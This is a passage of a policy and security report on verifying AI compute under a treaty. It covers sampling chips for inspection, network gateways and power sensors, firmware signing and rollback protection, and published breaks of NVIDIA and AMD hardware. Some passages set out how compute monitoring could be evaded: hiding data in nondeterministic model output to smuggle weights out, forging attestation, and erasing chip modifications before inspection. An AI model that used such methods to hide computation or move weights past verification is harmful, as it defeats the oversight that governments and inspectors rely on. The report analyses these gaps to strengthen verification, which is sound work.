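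Inspectors can also miss an alteration even when they image the part of the chip that contains it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied microscope images of four chips from manufacturing generations between 90 and 28 nanometres. In every generation, they found basic circuit elements that look the same but do different jobs, and the problem was worst at 28 nanometres. They used such look-alikes to design a back door in Ibex, the small processor core that OpenTitan uses, and this kind of inspection would not have revealed it. More sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the look-alikes, but it would cost more. Designers can also avoid the look-alikes with little loss of performance, and a treaty could require them to do so in new security processors.

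### How many chips to inspect

Because delayering destroys chips, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose someone has altered 100 chips out of 10,000, or 1%, and that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they take it apart. The formula for random attestation queries then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one in 299 inspections. Inspectors can't draw the same chip twice, so the exact chance that *n* inspections all miss is slightly lower than in that formula:

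(9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × (9,898 / 9,998) × …, with *n* factors.

The chance that inspectors miss every altered chip falls below 5% once they open 294 chips. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $8.8 million, not counting laboratory work. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they opened, they would need to open about 590.

| Altered chips out of 10,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
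|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling is therefore practical when a violation requires many altered chips, as secretly training a large model probably would. Harack and colleagues warn that in other cases a single altered chip might be enough, for example if it gave an outsider access to unencrypted data from a whole group of connected chips. Inspectors would have to destroy almost the entire stock to have a good chance of finding that one chip.

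If the designer put the same hidden function in every chip, inspectors would need to examine only one chip, provided that they could recognise the function. A small addition would be hard to find among the H100's 80 billion transistors, and comparing chips with each other wouldn't help, because they would all have it.

Scanning different layers of different copies of a chip works well for a flaw in every copy, but badly for rare alterations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are altered, and the alteration shows in only one of a chip's 100 layers. If inspectors scanned one randomly chosen layer of each chip, they would have only a 63% chance of finding even one altered chip, despite destroying all 10,000.

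Inspectors could instead watch the chips being designed and made. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance from the leading companies and their home governments, because inspections could reveal valuable trade secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available techniques and finds that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and suggests that neutral authorities could help overcome the industry's secrecy.

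### Sensors and records outside the chip

An inspecting state can't build its rival's GPUs, but it can buy a power meter or a network tap from a supplier it trusts. The inspected state would want to check these devices for spying equipment, which is much easier with a simple device than with a GPU. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, one uses security features in the chips, two use external devices, and three rely on people through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. These three need little new technology and could start soonest, but a small, loyal team might keep a violation secret.

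Network taps copy a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner has declared. Taps on the links between individual GPUs would reveal the most, but those links are proprietary and carry around a terabyte a second. Taps between servers are easier to install but miss what happens inside each server. Even these slower links carry about 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that recorded everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has found a reliable way to tell from such data whether a group of chips ran only the declared program.

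Sensors measure electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compare the total with the owner's declared jobs. They also rerun random parts of those jobs on trusted computers to check that the declared results are real, but an owner might fake records that pass a partial rerun. If the estimated total is uncertain by 5%, an owner with 10,000 chips might be able to use 500 of them for undeclared work. Reducing that uncertainty might require a sensor for every chip, and therefore millions of sensors. Power readings also don't reliably identify the type of work, even when the owner isn't hiding anything, according to Harack and colleagues.

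If inspectors need the same make of chip to rerun a job, they may again have to rely on firmware they can't trust. Baker and colleagues suggest having the owner convert the program to run on hardware the inspectors trust. Inspectors could also emulate the suspect chip in software, but one expert estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chip.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online proposal that assumes two hostile states, argues that totals such as the amount of computing used to train a model reveal too little, and that inspectors would need evidence about individual jobs. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that could collect this evidence at the edge of a data centre.

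1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header where the owner could hide information. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that the owner can't use their timing as a code. Where the gateway needs random numbers, both states help to generate them and neither can choose the result.
3. The gateway hashes the contents of the messages and sends the inspector only the hashes. The owner stores the contents.
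4. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks the results.

Each state watches the other's equipment through passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without using a processor, so neither has to trust a chip the other controls. With 3,200 random challenges, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported 0.1% of the records.

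The largest remaining gap is in the text that AI models produce. A rerun may not reproduce it exactly, so the owner could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making computations exactly repeatable would narrow this gap, and several groups have made progress on this.

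The gateway would make it harder to send the results of a secret computation out of the building, but it wouldn't prevent the computation. It would also be useless if the owner had another way to send data out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise avoids close inspection of chips but requires guards, access controls and wiring checks. Cankaya and colleagues have tested part of their design in a software simulation but haven't built the gateway. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

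### Why some still want firmware reports

Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because software on the chip can examine the code and data directly, while off-chip checks have to infer what the chip is doing. They consider off-chip checks most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. The tolerable amount will probably shrink as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

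If neither kind of check is good enough, the remaining options are to switch chips off or for states to give each other full access to the work on them. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that switching chips off would sacrifice the economic benefits of running AI models, and that full access would be more intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows both on-chip and off-chip methods but requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify adequately. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals and found that four included both on-chip and off-chip checks, while the rest included neither. They consider it an open question whether off-chip methods can cover every case.

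Combining several imperfect checks can make a violation harder to hide. If three independent checks each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. An owner would also have to make the chip's report, the network records and the power readings match the same false account. But the calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. For example, if the manufacturer understated the chip's speed, inspectors could misjudge both the power readings and the chip's own record of its work. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time, at least one does so in about 14% of inspections.

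Firmware control remains useful even to an inspector who doesn't trust the manufacturer's circuits. A hidden circuit has to be in the chip before it leaves the factory, so a government that hadn't planted one would need new firmware or new chips to cheat. A log, joint signing or a freeze could expose or block the new firmware, and inspectors could watch for new chips.

American inspectors have less reason to suspect NVIDIA, so they could still use reports from its GPUs in China. But they would need to know that the Chinese owner hadn't defeated the chip's signature checks or extracted its key.

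## Do signature checks and rollback protection hold against the chip's owner?

Most computer security assumes that a machine's owner wants its protections to work. Under a treaty, the owner may be trying to defeat them, with the chips in its own building and years to work on them. Such an owner would also keep old, flawed firmware that other customers are glad to replace. Vendor signing, public logs, joint signing and frozen firmware all fail if the owner can make the chip run unauthorised firmware.

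In 2026, researchers and hobbyists removed limits from several of NVIDIA's older chips. There is no sign that any of them had one of the company's signing keys.

### A mining card with an A100 inside

The most detailed evidence concerns the CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA introduced in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It uses the same silicon die as the A100, NVIDIA's Ampere-generation data-centre GPU. NVIDIA limited the mining card to 8 or 10 GB of memory and slowed much of its arithmetic, but many of the disabled parts still work. An owner who removes the limits gets something close to an A100.

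In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University described a way to remove many of the limits with software alone. According to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), Pry exploited a memory error in a start-up program that NVIDIA had signed. This gave Pry control of code in heavy-secure mode, which has access to nearly everything on the chip. The signature check worked correctly, since the program did come from NVIDIA. Pry says no way around the few remaining limits is known, but does not claim they are secure.

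By August, owners could download a free tool that does much of this for them. It increases the card's memory from 8 GB to 64 GB on one version and from 10 GB to 40 GB on another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. The article priced the card at $250.

*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a September talk at a Chaos Computer Club event in Germany, described restoring 64 GB of memory and 200 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA produces test and production versions of each piece of firmware, with different keys. Krohn's group guessed the badly chosen key that encrypts the test version, read the code and found a memory error in Booter, the program that checks GSP-RM on Ampere chips. The mathematical proofs that NVIDIA uses for some of its firmware would normally rule out such an error, so this part of Booter presumably had none.

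NVIDIA can repair Booter, but an owner who wants the flaw can keep using the old version unless rollback protection blocks it.

In November, a researcher who publishes as Kate went further by changing the chip's fuses. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reports that carefully timed drops in the supply voltage disrupt the circuit that controls the fuses. An owner can then burn fuses that NVIDIA had locked, including some that re-enable disabled parts of the chip. Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing.

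| Card | Usable memory | Trillions of operations a second in Kate's test |
|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX, software unlock | 64 GB (8 GB version) | 50.1 |
| CMP 170HX, fuses changed | 64 to 80 GB (8 GB version) | 85.9 |
| A100 as sold | 40 or 80 GB | 72.5 |

In a test of one kind of half-precision arithmetic, the modified card beat the A100 by 18% because it had 124 working computing units, compared with the 108 NVIDIA enables on the A100. Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the claim of beating an A100 rests on this single benchmark, so it may not hold for running or training AI models.

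The circuit board that causes the faults costs $8 to $10, according to Leong (2026) in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, but the work takes skill. It involves soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake can ruin the card, according to Ernicke in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. Nine of the ten cards that Kate examined had 80 GB of working memory, and the tenth had 64 GB.

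Other owners have since repeated the result. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions a hobbyist who succeeded after nearly 15 hours with help from AI coding tools, and others who failed while programming the fuses. The potential reward is large. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* compares a $2,500 mining card with a $20,000 A100.

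### What the fuse result implies for rollback counters

Rollback counters are often made of fuses, so an owner who can burn fuses at will might seem able to defeat them. The published results cover memory, computing units and connections, so what follows about rollback is inference.

Burning more fuses can't lower a counter that goes up by one with each burned fuse. It can't lower a binary number stored in fuses either, because changing a 0 to a 1 always makes the number larger. For example, 0101 (5) can become 0111 (7) but not 0100 (4). Kate confirms that nobody can restore a burned fuse at a reasonable cost. In the earlier example with five releases, a counter at 9 would still block the flawed release 8. An owner could push the counter past the newest release, but that would only disable the owner's chip.

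Fuses that relax restrictions when burned are more worrying. Kate criticises NVIDIA for using such fuses, when burning a fuse in a secure design should only tighten restrictions. If a chip had a fuse that switched off the rollback check, the owner could burn it without changing the counter. Caliptra has such a fuse, but it measures the fuse, so an inspector could detect the change. NVIDIA has not said whether its data-centre GPUs have one.

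A chip that misreads its fuses could be a bigger problem than one with extra fuses burned. Kate lists a case in which the chip reads every fuse as zero at start-up. If this happened to a rollback counter, the test *v*(*m*) ≥ *c* would become *v*(*m*) ≥ 0, and every release the vendor had ever signed would pass. The fuses would be unchanged, so an inspector who read the counter the next day would still find a 9.

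Designers can guard against this by storing the counter twice, the second time with every bit flipped, and having the chip refuse to start unless each copy is the inverse of the other. If both copies read as zero, the chip won't start. It is not publicly known whether NVIDIA's GPUs do this.

An inspector would notice at least some burned fuses on Hopper GPUs, since some chips failed attestation after NVIDIA's memory repairs burned fuses. The advisory about those failures does not mention rollback counters, and a brief misreading of the fuses might not affect the measurements.

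### Speed limits on gaming cards

In October, owners also removed a speed limit from NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards. NVIDIA halves the speed of one type of AI arithmetic on these cards, but not on workstation cards with the same chips. Free tools now remove the limit on the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series.

The tools doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations a second, according to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026). An independent owner measured gains of 12% to 34% in tests closer to real work. In the developer's tests, an RTX 3090 Ti went from 87.5 to 157.4 trillion operations a second. Chatbots still produce text at about the same speed, because memory limits them more than arithmetic does.

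Reports on the hack of NVIDIA's RTX 20, 30 and 40-series GPUs don't establish that it broke a signature check. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* calls the method a "firmware exploit", but TechSpot describes tools that change low-level settings before NVIDIA's driver loads and leave the driver and VBIOS unchanged. WinFuture's *Schlechte Nachricht für Gamer* (2026) traces the tools back to the work on the mining cards. The tools may reach the settings through a flaw similar to the one used on those cards.

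The changes leave the firmware intact, so an inspector could not detect them by comparing hashes of the VBIOS. According to WinFuture, the changes also disappear when the card loses power, so an owner could erase them by cutting the power before inspectors arrived.

### Earlier breaks

In April 2018, two groups of console hackers published a flaw in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in Nintendo's Switch. The flaw let anyone with physical access to the console run unsigned software. Nintendo had already sold nearly 18 million Switches, and no update could repair them because the boot ROM is read-only. NVIDIA could fix the flaw only in newly made chips.

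AMD's server processors are more relevant to a treaty, because researchers have used flaws in them to forge attestation. In 2019, Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert studied the first generation of AMD's EPYC processors, which report on the virtual machines they protect. AMD had already fixed the firmware flaws that the researchers used, but the processors still accepted older firmware. An owner could therefore reinstall a flawed version and extract a secret key unique to that processor. With the key, the owner could pass off an unprotected virtual machine as a protected one, and the key still worked after the owner installed the fixed firmware. The researchers concluded that no software update could fix the problem on those chips.

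AMD later tied the report-signing key to the firmware version, using a method similar to the one in Google's profile for DICE. In 2021, Buhren, Seifert and two colleagues used voltage faults to extract the secrets from which the processor derives that key. They could then calculate a valid key for any firmware version.

In 2025, researchers at Google found that AMD had used an unsuitable hash function in verifying microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. The processor checked AMD's public key by its hash, and the researchers could make their own key with the same hash and sign any microcode they liked. If the H100 also checks NVIDIA's key against a hash in its fuses, its security depends on the hash function used for that key. NVIDIA hashes the firmware images with SHA-384, which has no known weakness of this kind.

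AMD's attestation report includes version numbers, so a customer can check whether a machine has the repaired microcode and refuse to use the machine if it doesn't. A treaty inspector could apply the same rule, provided that the secrets used to sign the report were still safe.

### Leaked keys and a signed mistake

An attacker with the signing key doesn't need a flaw in the chip. In 2022, the group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and published two of its certificates for signing Windows software, along with their private keys. Criminals used the certificates to sign malware. Both had already expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ also got the keys that sign GPU firmware.

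The security firm Binarly found private firmware keys in data stolen from the computer maker MSI in 2023. The keys were for Intel Boot Guard, a secure boot system for PCs, and covered 116 MSI products. Those machines have a hash of the public key in their fuses, so MSI couldn't simply replace the key. Any accelerator with only one permanent key would have the same problem.

Test keys can also end up in shipped products. In 2024, Binarly reported that several manufacturers had shipped hundreds of computer models with a test key from the firmware company AMI, even though the key's certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of the key had leaked. An inspector reviewing an accelerator should therefore ask about its test keys as well as its production keys.

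The vendor can also defeat its own limits by accident. When NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 in February 2021, it halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum and said that the chip, firmware and driver together prevented anyone from removing the limit. Within three weeks, NVIDIA released a signed test driver containing internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but owners had already copied it. Without rollback protection that covered the driver, NVIDIA couldn't stop them from using it on those cards.

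### Faster chips and false reports

Most of the attacks on NVIDIA chips gave the owner more memory or speed. Forging an attestation report is different because the owner has to obtain the chip's private key or control the code that measures the firmware.

| Break | What failed | What the owner gained | Forged attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX, software (2026) | Signed start-up code | Memory and speed | No |
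| CMP 170HX, fuses (2026) | Fuse controller | More memory and speed | No |
| RTX 20, 30 and 40 (2026) | Protection of speed settings | Up to twice the peak speed | No |
| Tegra X1 (2018) | Boot ROM | Freedom to run any software | No |
| AMD EPYC (2019) | Rollback protection | The processor's secret key | Yes |
| AMD EPYC (2021) | Protection against voltage faults | Secrets behind the report-signing key | Yes |
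| AMD microcode (2025) | Hash function in the signature check | Freedom to run any microcode | Not demonstrated |

The NVIDIA cards in the table are poor tests of attestation because they predate Hopper, the generation in which NVIDIA introduced its confidential computing mode for GPUs. The older cards did not produce Hopper-style attestation reports that an attacker could try to forge.

Extra speed would still matter to an inspector who estimates how much computing a data centre has done. If 10,000 chips each ran 12% to 34% faster, as the RTX 4090 did, they could do the work of 11,200 to 13,400 chips. An A100 might also gain from Kate's method, since it uses the same die and has disabled computing units, although some of those units may be faulty.

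Inspectors also can't rely on the figures that a modified card reports, so they would have to run their own tests. Popular AI notes that an experimental setting makes the 10 GB mining card report 80 GB of memory, but that programs hang or fail when they use more than about 40 GB.

The mining-card attacks suggest one way to forge a report. Booter runs on SEC2. If Hopper's SEC2 firmware had a similar flaw and could use the GPU's identity key, an owner might be able to certify a false report-signing key. No public evidence shows that either condition holds.

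### Do any of the breaks reach Hopper?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of anyone running unauthorised firmware on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, bypassing its rollback protection or extracting its identity key. The known flaws in Hopper's firmware are less serious. For example, Mondoo's *CVE 2024 0141* lists the VBIOS flaw that NVIDIA fixed by March 2025 as a way to disable a GPU, with no effect on the secrecy or integrity of data.

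The Booter flaw doesn't carry over directly to Hopper, which starts through the FSP and doesn't use Booter. NVIDIA's consumer chips switched to the FSP after the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. In late October, WinFuture reported that nobody had a working method for the RTX 50 series, which uses Blackwell chips. That is mildly encouraging, though the tools for the older cards were only weeks old at the time.

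Some parts may have carried over to Hopper. It still has SEC2, whose start-up Gu and colleagues could not observe, and it is not public whether its fuse controller is new or a version of the one that failed on the A100's die. Pry's paper warns that flaws in signed firmware could also threaten confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell, according to King of Computer Media. The warning is based on a shared approach to security, and Pry has not demonstrated an attack on either. Pry recommends that customers ask vendors to analyse how their security code handles data copied directly into its memory. A treaty could make this analysis a condition of using the chips.

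One published attack undermines checks that involve Hopper GPUs without compromising the GPU itself. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to spy on a server's memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use for attestation. By combining a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report, they could make an unprotected AI workload look protected. An inspector who runs the verifier on their own computer would avoid part of this problem, but still couldn't trust a report about the driver or anything else on the server's processor.

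The lack of a public break is only weak evidence that Hopper is secure. Hobbyists will risk a $250 mining card more readily than a $30,000 H100. It also took five years for anyone to publicly bypass the CMP 170HX's limits, and the H100 has been on sale for about four. Kate published only after another researcher had independently found the same flaw, so at least one person had known about it without making it public. A government that learned to defeat an H100 would have strong reason to keep the method secret.

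Some owners of Hopper chips already have a strong motive to bypass these protections. The H20, NVIDIA's version for China, has only about 15% of the H100's peak speed in common AI arithmetic. If firmware or fuses account for much of that difference, removing the limits would be worth far more than unlocking a mining card. There is no public report that anyone has done so, which is slightly better evidence that the protections hold than the lack of such reports about H100s.

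### One card or ten thousand

A hobbyist needs to modify only one card, but a state hiding a large training run might need to modify thousands. At 15 hours a card, however, 100 workbenches running day and night could process 10,000 cards in about nine weeks. With the shortest and longest times per card that Ernicke gives, the work would take between four and 200 days. Circuit boards for all 100 workbenches would cost about $1,000. Ruined chips would cost more, but a government could afford to lose 1% of 10,000 H100s, which would be worth $3 million.

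Hiding the work would be the larger difficulty. Thousands of chips would have to leave their servers, and each would stop responding to an inspector's queries while it was on the workbench. If the servers were sealed and the queries frequent, the owner would struggle to explain the broken seals and missed responses. Inspectors could also check a random sample of boards for solder marks without destroying them. A software attack would avoid these problems, because an owner could apply it to every chip in the data centre at once. The flaws that Pry and Krohn described are therefore more worrying for a treaty than the fuse attack, even though the fuse attack unlocks more of the card.

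Extracting a chip's identity key could do more damage than making a single card run faster. In the attacks on AMD's processors, a customer would accept a report from any genuine processor, so an attacker could use one stolen key to fake reports for machines it had never opened. If treaty inspectors recorded every chip's public identity key at the start, the owner could use a stolen key only to fake reports for the chip it came from, and would have to repeat the extraction for each chip it wanted to hide.

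If the vendor secretly helped the owner, the owner would not need to attack the chips, because the vendor could sign any firmware the owner wanted.

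## Could a government use the vendor's key unseen?

For a government to use the vendor's key in secret, four things would have to happen.

1. The vendor cooperates, willingly or under orders.
2. Someone with the signing key signs the altered firmware.
3. The firmware gets onto the chips in the target data centre.
4. Nobody who would object notices.

If the vendor's home government wants to spy on a rival's data centre or disable it, the third step is the obstacle, because the rival's operator decides what to install. If the government wants to hide a forbidden training run in a data centre at home, the operator will help, and only the fourth step is an obstacle. Treaty inspections exist mainly to catch hidden training runs like this.

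### What American courts can order

The closest public precedent is the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016. After a shooting in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people, the FBI had one attacker's iPhone but couldn't unlock it. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign a version of the phone's software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. Apple was to tie the software to that phone's unique identifier so that it would run on no other device. A government could similarly ask a chip vendor to sign modified firmware that would run only on a specified list of GPUs.

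The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977, the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help with surveillance, after considering how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was and whether the help was necessary. Apple argued that Congress had never let courts force a company to write software, and that making Apple sign code it opposed violated its freedom of speech. Apple estimated the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

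On 29 February, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case. The California judge never ruled on Apple's objections. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because someone else had offered a way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the government can compel a company to sign software.

The Justice Department also hinted in a footnote that it could ask for Apple's source code and signing key instead. The FBI had already obtained a court order in 2013 for the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small email service that Edward Snowden had used. The judge fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it complied, and a gag order stopped its founder from telling customers why he was closing the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the order was lawful.

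The All Writs Act is poorly suited to compelling a vendor to help violate a treaty, because it needs an existing court matter, usually a search warrant, and hiding a training run from inspectors isn't a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is better suited to secret orders, because its court can require a company to give technical assistance with surveillance and keep it secret. No court has publicly ruled on whether that assistance could include signing firmware. To deceive inspectors at home, the American government would probably need a willing vendor or a new law.

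### British notices and Chinese intelligence law

Britain has a more explicit power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the recipient can't disclose it without permission. The law covers many online services and applies to companies abroad, but it probably doesn't cover a company that only sells chips.

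In January 2025, the British government gave Apple such a notice, demanding access to cloud backups encrypted so that Apple itself couldn't read them. Disclosing the notice was illegal, but it stayed secret for only a few weeks before The Washington Post revealed it on 7 February. Two weeks later, Apple withdrew that form of encryption from Britain instead of weakening it. The American intelligence chief said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October British newspapers reported a second notice limited to British users.

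A 2024 amendment lets ministers require some operators to tell the government in advance about technical changes that might reduce its access. If a country applied a similar rule to chip vendors, its government would learn of a vendor's plan to adopt joint signing before the vendor could carry it out.

Two Chinese laws are relevant to Huawei's Ascend chips, though neither mentions signing keys. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since the same year, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and security agencies. Huawei runs a cloud service, so at least part of the company is a network operator.

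A legal opinion that Huawei obtained from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun in 2018 concluded that these laws don't let the government force equipment makers to install back doors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the laws' wording matters little when no independent court could stop the government from insisting. Clarke's argument is stronger for an inspector's purposes. No Chinese company is known to have challenged such a demand in court, so outsiders can't point to a case where the legal limits held.

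| Power | What it can require | Public test on signing | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act | Help with an existing court order | Two judges disagreed in 2016; no appeal ruling | Courts can seal orders |
| US intelligence surveillance law | Technical help with approved surveillance | None | Built into the law |
| British capability notice | Maintaining the means to assist surveillance | Used against Apple's encryption; no known firmware case | Recipient can't disclose it |
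| Chinese intelligence and cybersecurity laws | Support for intelligence and security agencies | None | Must keep intelligence secrets |

### Stopping updates with export controls

A government has much clearer power to stop a vendor from sending firmware than to make it sign firmware. American export rules cover software as well as chips, so when the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, American companies needed a licence to supply it with either. A temporary licence let them keep sending updates for existing phones and networks. Commerce renewed it several times before letting it lapse in August 2020, so for 15 months the owners of those phones depended on a temporary American licence for some of their security repairs.

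The rules normally exempt bug fixes for legally obtained software, but generally not for companies on the Entity List. If Commerce listed a Chinese data-centre operator, NVIDIA might have to stop supplying it with firmware, including security fixes.

Some of these orders start out private. In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA disclosed the requirement within a week because it expected a charge of about $5.5 billion. A letter that blocked one customer's firmware update would cost NVIDIA very little, so it might never have to tell investors.

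Licensing also gives the government a way to persuade vendors. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In November 2026, Commerce issued rules extending the licence requirement to exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A company that needs this many approvals might find an informal request hard to refuse.

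NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also promises to share information about smuggling with the government. NVIDIA has created a national security team of people who have held government positions, led by a vice president who reports to Huang. All of this concerns export rules and does not show that NVIDIA would sign a hidden function, but the testimony would give a Chinese official little reassurance.

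### China's complaint about the H20

The public argument over government control of NVIDIA's chips began with American plans to stop smuggling. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, wanted rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act that month. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments to partner countries.

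On 31 July, about two weeks after the United States said it would let H20 sales to China resume, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the chip and provide documents. The regulator cited the security of Chinese users' data and American proposals for tracking chips, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had described remote shutdown technology for NVIDIA's chips as mature.

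NVIDIA denied having any back doors. Its August statement opposed kill switches but not monitoring tools that the owner chooses to install. There appears to be no public technical evidence for the Chinese allegation, but NVIDIA has not given outsiders a way to disprove it. Its denial also covers only existing chips and firmware. Whoever holds the signing key could later authorise a shutdown function, so a regulator worried about American pressure would want to know who controls future updates.

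The Chip Security Act has moved forward since then but had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In November, Newsroom America listed it among three chip bills that could be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The group probably includes this one.

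The committee's version allows a chip security mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or physical, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Regular on-site audits would count. Commerce would decide which mechanism to require, so it could satisfy the law without changing the firmware.

Commerce would have a year after the act passed to require a first mechanism for exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If Congress passed the act this month, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030. The act would also require companies to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof a mechanism.

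Rehman points out that the bill would let Commerce keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. The record could help verify a treaty, and Rehman argues that it should be compulsory for that reason. The American government would also know from the record which chips to name in a firmware order against one foreign data centre.

If Commerce chose a firmware mechanism, NVIDIA would have a public legal duty to sign firmware containing it, which would be very different from obeying a secret order. But foreign operators would then have to accept regular updates to a component that the American government had specified, and they might struggle to tell whether an update changed the tracking or something else.

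### What Fleet Intelligence reports

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional GPU-monitoring service that doesn't need new firmware, and repeated that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Less than a year later, on 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The requirement does not cover every foreign cloud company.

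NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the millions the company has sold, and about as many as one very large data centre might hold.

Operators install a program called an agent on each server. It collects the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors, along with details of the server and its software. It sends this data to NVIDIA's cloud service, which keeps it for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The new requirement is meant to let customers confirm each GPU's identity and location when American export officials audit them.

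The tool estimates a GPU's location from the time messages take to travel between it and NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide compares its accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* km away. A reply to a server in Singapore within 20 milliseconds would rule out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The distance limit applies to a particular chip only if that chip signs the reply, since otherwise a computer closer to the server could answer in its place.

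The tracking runs through an ordinary software agent that the operator controls, although Udinmwen's article describes it as hardware-level. The operator can stop the agent or remove its credentials with the commands in NVIDIA's *Usage*, and the agent then sends nothing. NVIDIA could notice that the data had stopped and refuse to sell that operator more chips. It couldn't use the agent to switch off the chips, as Tom's Hardware notes, because the agent only reads data.

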